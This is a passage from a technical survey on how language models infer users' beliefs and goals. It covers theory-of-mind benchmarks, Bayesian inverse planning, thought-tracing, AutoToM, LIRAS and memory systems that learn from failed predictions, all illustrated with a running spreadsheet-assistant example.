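*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called thought-tracing, found that the reasoning models of the time were not consistently better than ordinary ones. Reasoning models might be expected to avoid leakage without extra help, since they can work out who saw what before they answer. On MMToM-QA, OpenAI's o1 did score 76.5%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt. But on FANToM, GPT-4o answered every question about a conversation correctly 40.7% of the time, while o3-mini did so at most 1.9% of the time.

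Longer output was not reliably more accurate either. On a reworded version of ToMi, o3-mini scored 64% overall at both its lowest and its highest reasoning effort. Between those two settings, its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions, where the character's belief matches the facts, fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. With more reasoning, the model seems to have become more likely to conclude that a character's belief was out of date, whether or not it was. This is the opposite of leakage, and on a test with only false-belief questions it would have looked like a large improvement. An assistant with this tendency would keep directing the spreadsheet user to the new copy after the user had opened it and found a real mistake.

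These results date from early 2025, and two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones. In every pairing within a model family, the reasoning model scored higher on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, but lower on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

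Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions of this kind, but their output limit may have cut off some of the answers they counted as wrong. They limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. One would expect this rise if long reasoning had been causing mistakes, but also if the model had been running out of tokens before it could answer.

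The opposing study is de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new variants of familiar tests and gave them to Claude with its reasoning on and off. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. In one variant, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, without giving it a new ability. The test is very small, though, and people graded it by hand. The study relies on Kim and colleagues' figures for evidence from larger benchmarks.

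Reasoning did not help with another variant. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes out, and Lin moves it to a suitcase in the same room. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. It accounted for Adu missing the move but overlooked that Adu would presumably see the flower on walking back in. All the models tested, including GPT-5, got this wrong.

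The studies suggest that reasoning helps when a model uses it to work out what the person could observe, and that making the reasoning longer doesn't reliably help by itself. UserHarness is consistent with this, since its models wrote fewer than 200 tokens per question on average. But newer models have replaced all the reasoning models in these comparisons, so we can't tell from these results how much reasoning a developer should allow a current model.

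### When nobody states what the user saw

In nearly all of these tests, the story makes clear what the character saw. For example, Liam left before Owen moved the radish, so Liam didn't see it move. But an assistant is seldom told what the user sees, such as which file is on their screen.

Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-world writing. One came from a blog post whose writer wondered why a romantic interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo, writing from that person's point of view, suggested that schoolwork might have taken priority. It correctly inferred this from a passing mention of studying. Often, however, the model invented what the person knew or thought, and in one case it based a detailed perspective on a premise that was not in the question.

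The spreadsheet table has the same weakness, because it assumes that the user has the original open. If the user has instead opened the new copy and found a wrong subtotal, the option check will accept the claim it rejected before. The assistant may have some evidence of which file the user has open. It can check whether its own reply mentioned a new copy, the software may report the open file, and the user may quote a figure that appears in only one of them. Even then, a rule that works in stories can fail with real users. For example, UserHarness assumes that people who receive a message update their beliefs, but a busy user may not have read the whole message.

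The option check does not catch a wrong guess at this first step. If the assistant is wrong about which file is open, it can still produce a record in which the user's belief, goal and message all fit together.

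## Weighing rival explanations of what a user says

An assistant is less likely to act on a wrong guess about which file is open if it keeps considering several explanations and adjusts its confidence in each as the user writes more. Bayesian theory of mind does this with probabilities, rating each possible combination of beliefs and goals by how likely it was beforehand and how probable it makes the observed behaviour.

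### Running a planner backwards

The approach grew out of research on how people interpret movement. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or posted a letter and set off on her next errand, or she may be erratic. Her movements fit all of these explanations, so an observer also needs some idea of which goals people tend to have.

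A planning program takes a goal and works out which actions would reach it at the lowest cost. Inverse planning uses such a program in the other direction. For each goal the person might have, it computes how probable the person's actual movements would be, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(goal | actions, environment) ∝ p(actions | goal, environment) × p(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal in these surroundings before the person did anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would act this way here. Their product is proportional to (∝) the posterior on the left, the probability of the goal now that the observer has seen the actions. To turn the products into probabilities, the observer divides each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals.

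The likelihood depends on the assumption that people mostly choose efficient ways to get what they want. Baker and colleagues give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value). The value is higher for actions that reach the goal with less effort, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If one action is worth one unit more than the only alternative, a person with a β of 2.5 takes it 92% of the time, while a person with a β of zero chooses at random.

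Actions a person could have taken but didn't are also evidence. In one of the experiments, an animated figure walked around a wall toward one of two possible goals. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one goal, observers thought that goal less likely because the figure had ignored the gap. Similarly, a user who has found a faulty cell would probably name it, so "It's still wrong" with no further detail is weak evidence against the user having found one.

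The 2009 model assumes that the person knows everything about their surroundings, so it cannot represent a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped this assumption. For a single action, their formula is

p(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ p(A | B₁, D) × p(B₁ | P, B₀) × p(P | S) × p(B₀, D, S)

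| Symbol | Meaning | In the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The situation | Which files exist, what they contain and which one is open |
| P | What the person perceives | The total on the screen |
| B₀ | The person's belief beforehand | That the assistant has corrected the open file |
| B₁ | The person's belief after perceiving P | That the correction failed |
| D | The person's desires | To have a correct total |
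| A | The person's action | Writing "It's still wrong" |

The last factor on the right-hand side, the prior, is the joint probability of the initial belief, the desires and the situation. The other factors, from right to left, are the probabilities that this situation produces this percept, that the percept changes the belief from B₀ to B₁, and that someone with this belief and these desires acts as the person did. UserHarness follows the same chain forwards, from observation to belief to action, and treats each link as certain, whereas the formula works backwards from the action. Because S is one of the unknowns, an assistant can learn something about the spreadsheet, as well as the user, from a complaint.

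Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student can see a Korean food truck, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. Across 73 such scenarios, the model's inferences correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of desires and 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief judgements at all. A rule of thumb based on the direction of movement predicted them about as well as the full model, at 0.77, but did much worse on desires, at 0.62.

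These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The student was a moving triangle with no real desires, so the experiment could not test whether the observers or the model were right about him.

### Two messages from the spreadsheet user

The same calculation works for the three explanations of "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself." The numbers are invented, and the likelihoods are for any message to this effect, not for the exact words. The user then adds, "the new total is 40 short".

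| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of first message | Probability after first message | Likelihood of second message | Probability after second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the old copy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Has found a real error | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Has run out of time | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

For the first message, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, which add up to 0.34. Dividing each product by 0.34 gives the probabilities in the fourth column, which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding. These become the priors for the second message.

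Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. The first message favours the old copy over a real error by 2.5 to 1, and the second favours a real error by 10 to 1. Together they favour a real error by 4 to 1. The probability that the user has run out of time hardly changes, because neither message gives much evidence about that.

The table applies only if the user's situation stayed the same between the messages. The user may have had the old copy open at first and then found the new one, so that the leading explanation after each message was right at the time. A system that follows a conversation therefore has to allow for changes in the user's situation within each explanation, as well as judge how likely each explanation is.

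### Thought-tracing

The food-truck model can compute its likelihoods because the student can make only a few moves, each taking a known amount of effort. There is no such list of what a user might write. Kim and colleagues designed thought-tracing for ordinary text. In this method, a language model proposes the explanations and judges how well they fit. Its structure comes from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that use a limited number of weighted guesses to track something hidden that changes over time.

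The procedure first separates the person's actions, including what they say, from everything else that happens in a text. The language model notes what the person perceived at each step. It then writes four hypotheses about the person's mental state in plain language and gives each a weight of one quarter. At every later step, it rewrites each hypothesis to reflect what has happened since, a process called propagation. For instance, "the user has the old copy open" might become "the user has now found the new copy and is checking it".

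Whenever the person acts, the model judges how likely the action would be under each hypothesis. It picks one of six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts these to numbers and scales them so they add up to one. Kim and colleagues found that this worked better and gave more stable results than using the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the text.

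After a few steps, one hypothesis may hold nearly all the weight, so that the others waste computation. The program detects this with the effective sample size, which is usually computed as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of hypotheses when all the weights are equal, and one when a single hypothesis has all the weight. After the first spreadsheet message it is

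1 / (0.59² + 0.24² + 0.18²) ≈ 2.3

out of a possible 3. Thought-tracing resamples when the figure falls below 2, so it would leave these hypotheses alone. To resample, it draws four new hypotheses from the existing ones at random, in proportion to their weights, which tends to duplicate the strong ones and drop the weak. If the hypotheses share too many words, the model rewords them. Finally, it writes a summary for each step that gives more space to the hypotheses with more weight, and inserts it into the text at that point. A model can then read the annotated text and answer questions about the person.

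The update rule, as Kim and colleagues write it, departs from Bayes' rule because it calculates a hypothesis's new weight from the latest action alone, ignoring its earlier weight. After the second spreadsheet message, the weights would be 0.07, 0.67 and 0.27, which is close to the exact answer. But if the user then wrote something equally likely under all three explanations, the weights would become equal, whereas Bayes' rule would leave them unchanged. The procedure still retains some of the earlier evidence, because the model rereads the story so far when it rewrites a hypothesis, and because resampling has already removed some weak hypotheses.

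The model is also given the action before it rewrites the hypotheses, and it then scores them on how well they explain that action. It can make every hypothesis fit, so the scores may barely distinguish them. Full sequential Monte Carlo corrects the weights for this, but Kim and colleagues left the correction out because it needs probabilities that most commercial models don't provide. Rewording also doesn't add alternatives when the hypotheses all give the same explanation.

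Thought-tracing nevertheless raised GPT-4o's scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Thought-tracing | Thought-tracing, then step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded ToMi | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| FANToM (every question about a conversation) | 11.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.7% |
| MMToM-QA | 56.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |

On FANToM, a step-by-step prompt did about as well as thought-tracing, but combining them did better than either alone. The advantage on MMToM-QA is doubtful. The paper reports that the step-by-step prompt scored 82.3% on belief questions and 56.1% on goal questions, which average about 69%, but its table lists the average as 56.0%. If the separate scores are right, thought-tracing added nothing to step-by-step reasoning there.

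The method did worst on questions about goals, and without a step-by-step prompt it lowered accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions for all four models tested. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on them fell from 42.9% to 27.6%, enough to lower its average on the whole benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that many of the errors occurred because the models guessed that a person searching a home wanted an object they had repeatedly come across and left where it was. A person who wanted the object would have picked it up, so a sound likelihood judgement should have ruled out that guess.

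Further tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from working out what the person perceived. Removing that step lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points on the reworded ToMi and 17 on FANToM. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered it by only 4.2 points on ToMi and did not lower it on FANToM. The questions in these benchmarks are mostly about who saw what, so weighing the hypotheses makes little difference. But on MMToM-QA, where the evidence is a person's search through a home, equal weights lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by nine points, while removing the perception step lowered it by two.

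### Letting the system choose what to consider

Thought-tracing gives every hypothesis the same open form. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the mental state into separate variables, as Baker and colleagues do, and selects the ones each question needs. A question about what a person believes may not require knowing the person's goal, and considering the goal takes more computation.

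AutoToM begins with the last event in a story and the smallest set of variables that could answer the question. A language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates each conditional probability separately, such as how likely a person is to see something in a given situation, or to take an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM discards values that look very unlikely, multiplies the remaining probabilities together, and adds up the results for each possible answer.

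It then scores the set of variables by the formula

U = −H − 0.02 × n

where n is the number of hidden variables and H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. To compute H, the program multiplies each answer's probability by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. H is zero when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The program adds whichever variable raises U the most, and keeps adding variables as long as they reduce the entropy by more than they cost. If U is still below −0.693, it includes the previous event in the story and tries again.

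In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses for a bouquet, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She then starts arranging them. AutoToM first models only what Kavya observed and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two hidden variables is 0.04, so U is −0.733, just below the threshold. The program then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes her action into account. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97. The entropy falls to 0.135, so U rises even though the extra variable adds 0.02 to the penalty.

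Using GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 80.93% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o alone. Qian and colleagues report a slightly higher score for AutoToM. It scored 82.68% when researchers chose its variables by hand for each benchmark, so automating that choice lowered the average by less than two points. Making AutoToM consider every event in a story lowered its average to 77.98% and nearly doubled the text it processed. AutoToM also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions from 32.33% to 62.33%, on a larger set of questions than the one on which thought-tracing did badly. Estimating how likely an action is for each combination of belief and goal may prevent the mistake about ignored objects, though nobody has directly compared the two methods on this.

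The method takes about 30 calls to the language model for each question. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but an assistant that did this after every message would be slow and expensive.

### Having a model write the agent

In both of these systems, the language model supplies the probabilities. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) go back to computing them with a planning program. Their system, LIRAS, uses a language model to turn a description of a situation into two pieces of code. One defines the objects, the possible actions and their effects. The other describes the agent, including what it might want or believe, the costs of its actions and what it can see. The language model also converts pictures of the agent's movements into a list of actions. A program then carries out inverse planning much as Baker and colleagues did,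 but on a model written for that situation.

On the food-truck animations, LIRAS's correlation with human judgements was 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The correlations for OpenAI's o3, using step-by-step reasoning, were 0.52 and 0.45. Ying and colleagues also gave LIRAS's code to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model that had written it, and had the model answer the questions itself. Its correlations were 0.03 and 0.19. The model could describe the situation well enough for a program to reason about it, but could not do the reasoning itself. This is a reason for caution about systems that depend on a language model's own estimates of likelihood. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

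LIRAS also adapts when the rules change. In another set of animations, a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach one of four gems. In one maze, people who had read that each key opens only one door thought the player was heading for gem B, while people who had read that keys could be reused saw the same moves and thought gems A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same shift, but the other models still rated B more likely. Across all the mazes with reusable keys, LIRAS's correlation with people was 0.75 and o3's was 0.52. In the other four versions of the game, o3 did about as well as LIRAS.

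All these situations take place on small grids, and the instructions list every action and rule, but a conversation has no grid and no such list. A developer could perhaps write such a model for a few things that a spreadsheet user does, such as opening a file, editing a cell or giving up, and leave the language model to judge the wording of messages. Nobody has tested this on real users.

### How the weighing can go wrong

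Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations on the list, even if the true one isn't there. For example, the spreadsheet may be correct, and the user may be comparing it with an out-of-date invoice that is 40 higher. That would explain "the new total is 40 short" at least as well as a real error does, but the table has no row for it. An assistant that relied on the table would probably apologise for a mistake it hadn't made. The final probabilities don't show that an explanation is missing. If every likelihood in the table were a hundred times smaller, all three explanations would fit badly, but the final probabilities would be the same. A system can guard against this by checking the likelihoods before it scales them, and looking for new hypotheses if it rates the user's message "very unlikely" under all the existing ones.

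The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested in 2009 allowed each person only one fixed goal, so it could explain the woman who turned and ran only by treating her as erratic. In their first experiment, a model that allowed goals to change matched people's judgements best. An assistant that considers too few explanations may likewise attribute a user's behaviour to carelessness when the user has a good reason for it.

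The result also depends heavily on likelihoods that nobody has measured. The table gives a user with the old copy open only a 0.05 chance of writing about "the new total". But this user thinks the old copy is the corrected one and might well call its total new. If the likelihood were 0.20, the old copy and a real error would tie at about 0.43 each. A model choosing from a scale of six verbal options could make that change by moving one step. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and a user's likely states are often similar.

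Repetition causes a related error. Suppose the user had sent the first message twice. Multiplying by the same likelihoods again would raise the probability of the old-copy explanation from 0.59 to 0.75, although the user had added no new information. To avoid this, the likelihood of each message has to be calculated given the messages before it. The thought-tracing formula does this, but a language model's verbal ratings may not do so in practice.

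People also don't always act rationally. Baker and colleagues generated 78 food-truck scenarios and left out five in which no rational agent would have behaved as the agent did. A lower β allows for occasional bad choices, but it treats them as random, and users' mistakes can be systematic. For example, someone who never reads beyond the first line of a reply will miss the location of the new copy every time. In their 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that people expect too much rationality of one another, so a model that matches how observers interpret behaviour could still be wrong about the behaviour itself. A system that developers tune to agree with human observers could copy the observers' mistakes.

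Another weakness of AutoToM is that it chooses variables by how certain they make the answer. This seems to work on benchmarks, where adding variables raised average accuracy from 76.92% to 80.93%. But a variable that introduces a false assumption can also increase certainty, and it scores just as well. The threshold is also lenient, since with three hidden variables, a choice between two answers passes once one of them reaches about 67%. The later conference version of *AutoToM* reports confidence estimates that resemble people's, but people can be overconfident too, so this doesn't establish that the estimates are calibrated.

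In the spreadsheet example, the entropy is 0.96 after the first message and 0.89 after the second. By this measure the assistant has learned almost nothing, but its leading explanation has changed from the old copy to a real error, which also changes the reply it should send. If the user had written only the first message, a search for extra variables might have raised the probability of the old-copy explanation from 59% to near certainty.

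## Learning about one user from wrong predictions

Weighing rival explanations helps within a conversation, but the next conversation starts with no information about the user unless the system has stored some. If it stored everything, the useful parts would be hard to find. One way to choose is for the system to predict what the user will do, compare the prediction with what they actually do, and, when it was wrong, store whatever would have made it better.

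### What surprise reveals

The idea borrows from violation of expectation, a method in developmental psychology. Infants can't say what they expect, but they tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so researchers time how long they look. In a 2005 experiment that Leer and colleagues cite, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a person hiding a toy in one of two boxes. The infants looked longer when the person later searched somewhere other than where she believed the toy was, even if her belief was false. Psychologists still dispute what these long looks mean, since children about two years older fail false-belief tests that require them to answer a question.

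In such experiments, researchers use the infant's surprise to infer what it expected. Leer and colleagues treat surprise as a way of learning, which is closer to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and learns from its errors. On this view, an observer learns little from someone who behaves as expected. Leer and colleagues also cite evidence that adults learn surprising information better if they deliberately predict the outcome first.

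A wrong prediction shows that an observer's understanding of a user is incomplete, but not what is missing. *DEEPER Insight into Your User* (2025), which refines descriptions of users from failed predictions, gives the example of a one-star film rating. The viewer may have disliked the story, the pacing or the genre, and the observer can't tell which from the rating alone.

### The 2023 procedure

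Leer and colleagues applied the idea to Bloom, an AI tutor that ran on GPT-4. They call their technique metacognitive prompting, though it is debatable whether a model that writes notes for its own later use is thinking about its thinking. For each message from the user, the procedure has six steps:

1. The model writes down its reasoning about the user's mental state, the user's likely next messages, and a list of further information that would improve the prediction.
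2. The system uses this list to search its stored facts about the user, in a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning.
3. In a separate step, the model revises its prediction in the light of those facts.
4. When the user replies, the model compares the reply with the revised prediction and notes what it got wrong and why.
5. From this comparison and the latest exchange, the model writes one or more new facts about the user.
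6. The system checks that the new facts are not redundant and stores them.

Suppose the assistant in the spreadsheet example expected thanks and instead got "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself." The model might write "The user checks whichever file is already open", which could help next time, or "The user gives up easily", which could be false. The last step would store either one because it checks only for redundancy. This matters for applications other than the tutor, since LangChain's *Violation of Expectations Chain* offers the procedure to developers as a ready-made component.

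### The test on an AI tutor

Leer and colleagues ran two versions of Bloom side by side. One used the procedure, and the other predicted the user's next message from the current conversation alone. They kept only conversations of at least three turns, leaving 59 conversations (329 messages) with the procedure and 55 (637 messages) without it. GPT-4 then rated how well each prediction matched what the user wrote.

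| GPT-4's rating of the prediction | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 35 (11%) | 96 (15%) |
| Somewhat accurate | 78 (24%) | 77 (12%) |
| Neutral | 17 (5%) | 22 (3%) |
| Poor | 90 (27%) | 170 (27%) |
| Wrong | 109 (33%) | 272 (43%) |

Of the predictions not rated neutral, 36% received one of the top two ratings with the method and 28% without it. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the method made no difference, was 5.97. If every rating were independent, a value this high would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

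The improvement comes entirely from the "somewhat accurate" row, where the share nearly doubled (the paper reports a 51% increase). "Wrong" ratings fell, but so did "very accurate" ones. A model that had learned nothing about the user would produce the same pattern if it covered more possibilities in each prediction, because it would be roughly right more often and exactly right less often.

GPT-4 also judged its own predictions, and the paper reports no human check of the ratings. The ratings were not independent, because a tutor that has misread a student may get several messages in a row wrong. There were about eight non-neutral ratings per conversation. If ratings from the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.1, the usual correction would divide the chi-square by about 1.7, leaving 3.5, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

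The version with the method was slower, and Leer and colleagues think this is why its conversations were only about half as long. The two sets of messages therefore come from different stages of a conversation, and it isn't clear which version this favours.

Even a real improvement might not come from the stored facts, because the control version lacked both the facts and the revision step. A better control would also revise its predictions, but with no stored facts or with facts about another user. The score measured predictions of the next message, not whether the model had inferred the user's state correctly. Leer and colleagues expected predictions to improve as the store filled up, but they did not report whether this happened, so the test doesn't show that the tutor's understanding of any user improved over time.

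### Later tests of learning from errors

Better evidence supports using failed predictions to decide what to store. In *What Deserves Memory*, Ma, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave a model a short cue about a stretch of conversation and had it predict the content from its existing knowledge. The system then stored only what the prediction had missed. Using this store, GPT-4o-mini answered 65.0% of questions about long dialogues correctly, compared with 52.0% when the system extracted facts directly from the text. For GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were 74.9% and 65.5%.

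These questions test recall of what people said, not what they believed or felt. On another benchmark, the full system also had trouble with facts that had changed. GPT-4o-mini answered 61.5% of those questions correctly with the system and 78.2% with the whole conversation history. The stronger model did slightly better with the system than with the whole history.

A system can also draw the wrong conclusion from one odd event. In *PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model practises by predicting actions already recorded in a person's history. After each attempt, the model proposes changes to its notes. The system rejects proposals that would still hold if the person's history had been quite different, which should catch statements true of nearly everyone, like those in Forer's personality sketch. It also rejects proposals that fit only the situation they came from. Every five rounds,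 it changes the notes, but only where several proposals agree.

The notes include warnings about the model's own biases, such as paying too much attention to recent events, so a failed prediction doesn't have to lead to a claim about the user. On a test of predicting what people would do on a short-video platform, the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed actions and false alarms, was 31.6 out of 100. It fell to 28.8 when the system adopted proposals without requiring agreement. This is evidence for waiting before changing a user's record, though the test measured predictions of behaviour, not of mental states.

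Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, guards against overreaction in another way. When a prediction fails, a model slightly revises its description of the user. If the new description differs too much in meaning from the old one, the system blends the two. Wu tested this on 100 Reddit users who had judged whether strangers were in the wrong in personal disputes. The method correctly predicted 61% of their verdicts, compared with 58% for a model given no information about them and 56% for one given their recent messages. Guessing would score 50%. Each user contributed one verdict, so the method predicted three more verdicts correctly than the model given no information.

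In Wu's pilot, which used the autobiographies of six people including Charles Darwin, a model picked the author's real statement from a pair 94% of the time when given recent messages, and 81% of the time when given the revised descriptions. A rule that resists sudden change also has a drawback, because it preserves early mistakes as effectively as correct inferences.

### Reasoning over stored conversations

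Newer systems also draw conclusions from what they store. Honcho, the memory service from Plastic Labs, first extracts what a user explicitly stated. According to its documentation, it then makes deductions from these statements and looks for patterns across many messages. A background process called the Dreamer checks the stored conclusions for redundancies and contradictions.

Plastic Labs says in its January 2026 announcement of Honcho 3 that this process also forms hypotheses to test against new data. That is the closest equivalent to the 2023 procedure, although neither page describes predicting each message in advance. The company reports 90.4% on one memory benchmark and 89.9% on another, but these mostly test recall. It also says that recall tests no longer mean much when the conversations are short enough for a model to read whole.

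*Don't Box Me In* (August 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of the other speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. After each message, a model can add an entry, revise it, withdraw it or leave it alone, and the system applies only changes above a confidence threshold. In role-played conversations, the system's overall score was 3.80, and it fell to 3.66 when the researchers turned off the inference of hidden mental states but kept the rest of the memory. This suggests that the inferences helped, but each role-play was a single conversation, so the results don't show how well the record would work over months with one user.

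*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that learns about a user from screenshots, notifications and files. It stores each inference with a confidence, the observations behind it, the reasoning, and how quickly it is likely to go out of date. When a related observation arrives, the system retrieves the old inference and rewrites it. In a trial, 18 people let the system read 200 of their emails and judged about 76% of its inferences correct. Some of these would be hard to get wrong, such as the inference that one participant was aware that investments can lose money.

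The trial also tested the confidence values with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The full system scored 0.17. Giving every inference a 76% chance would have scored about 0.18, so the system's confidence did little to separate its right inferences from its wrong ones. When the system couldn't search for old inferences, it scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every inference a 50% chance, so revision evidently depends on finding the old inference that needs revising.

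### How a stored mistake spreads

A wrong inference does more harm once a system treats it as a fact. Suppose that after the first complaint about the spreadsheet, the assistant stores "This user looks at old copies." From then on, it considers an old copy nine times as likely as a real error. A month later, the user complains about another total, in words that are three times as likely if the error is real. If the assistant had started with the two explanations equally likely, it would now give a real error a 75% probability. With the stored entry, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of an old copy, so it gives that explanation a 75% probability instead.

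The assistant then records that the user has again looked at an old copy, which raises the starting odds to, say, 19 to 1. After another similar complaint, it puts the probability that the user is looking at an old copy at 86%. Both complaints were evidence against the stored inference, but the assistant has counted them in its favour. Its replies can make this worse, because a user who keeps getting directions to the right file will probably become curt, and the assistant may then store that they are impatient.

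Working systems have features that could allow this. In *Don't Box Me In*, the model reads the memory before it makes each new inference. It is instructed to report a change of belief only when the user clearly contradicts an intention in memory, but users are unlikely to contradict an inference they have never seen. It is also instructed to file a person's communication style and social tendencies with stable facts such as their name and job, although the system inferred the style and tendencies from the conversation.

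Revision can also make an inference stronger than the evidence supports. In an example from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, the system infers with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that a user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. It then infers, also at 6, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines these into a broader claim, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. In the email trial, though, the system's confidence was more often too low than too high.

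### Keeping a mistake from spreading

A more careful record of the first spreadsheet complaint might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inference | The user had the old copy open |
| Source | The user's message, and an assistant reply that did not mention a new copy |
| Rival explanations | A real error remains, or the user has run out of time |
| Confidence | 0.59 |
| Date | 3 March, 14:10 |
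| Expires | When the user opens another file, or at the end of the task |
| Correction | Lowered to 0.16 after the user wrote "the new total is 40 short" |

The source matters most because it lets the system reinterpret the user's own words without relying on the stored inference. It also shows when two entries rest on the same message, so the system doesn't count that message twice. An entry that rests only on other inferences should not count as new evidence.

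The date shows which of two conflicting entries is newer, but it doesn't show how long either stays true. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, a model therefore gives each inference its own decay value, and when the system searches its memory, it multiplies an entry's relevance by

exp(−2 × decay × age in days).

The paper assigns a decay value of 1.0 to being a PhD student, which lasts for years, and 0.6 to debugging a memory leak. Under the formula as printed, the PhD entry would keep 14% of its weight after a day and the memory leak entry 30%, so the longer-lasting fact would fade faster. A developer who copies the formula should reverse the scale. Even then, gradual decay suits lasting interests better than an entry like the one in the table, which should expire with a particular event.

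Users can correct mistakes that their later messages would not reveal. Gena recommends that they be able to see and contest what a system assumes about them, and the system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* lets them edit or delete any inference. When a user deletes an entry, a system also has to withdraw whatever it concluded from that entry, which it can do only if it has recorded how its conclusions depend on one another. If the user deletes "had the old copy open" but the assistant keeps "is careless with files", which it inferred from that entry, the mistake will still affect how it interprets their messages.

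## Training models to infer users' states

Most of the methods described so far change only the prompt, program or memory around the language model. Developers can also train the model itself, but they need a signal that separates good inferences from bad ones. The obvious signal is the user's true state, which ordinary records of conversations don't contain.

Much of this work concerns user simulators, models that play the user so that developers can test or train an assistant. A good simulator has to predict how a person would react to a news story or an assistant's answer, and an assistant needs much of the same ability.

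### What imitation teaches

Developers usually train a simulator by supervised fine-tuning, which means adjusting the model to give a higher probability to what real users wrote. For a reply made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(wᵢ | history, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Every token counts equally in this sum. In "It's still wrong. Never mind, I'll do it myself", most tokens reflect how the user writes, and hardly any depend on which file is open. A model can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning that this user writes short, blunt sentences, without learning why the user is giving up.

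Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, give the example of a fine-tuned model that reproduces a commenter's frequent emojis but misses the main points of the person's real comment. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real replies, its average score for matching the content of users' replies fell from 9.5 to 6.5 out of 100. It copied users' tone well, but it wrote too much and frequently took the opposite side from the real user. The LLM judge penalised replies much longer than the real one, so length may explain part of the fall.

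Imitation can teach a model more than style. On conversations with AI assistants, the same training raised the model's average score for matching users' states from 7.6 to 9.9. The training objective allows a model to learn about users' reasons but doesn't require it.

### Scoring a state against the real reply

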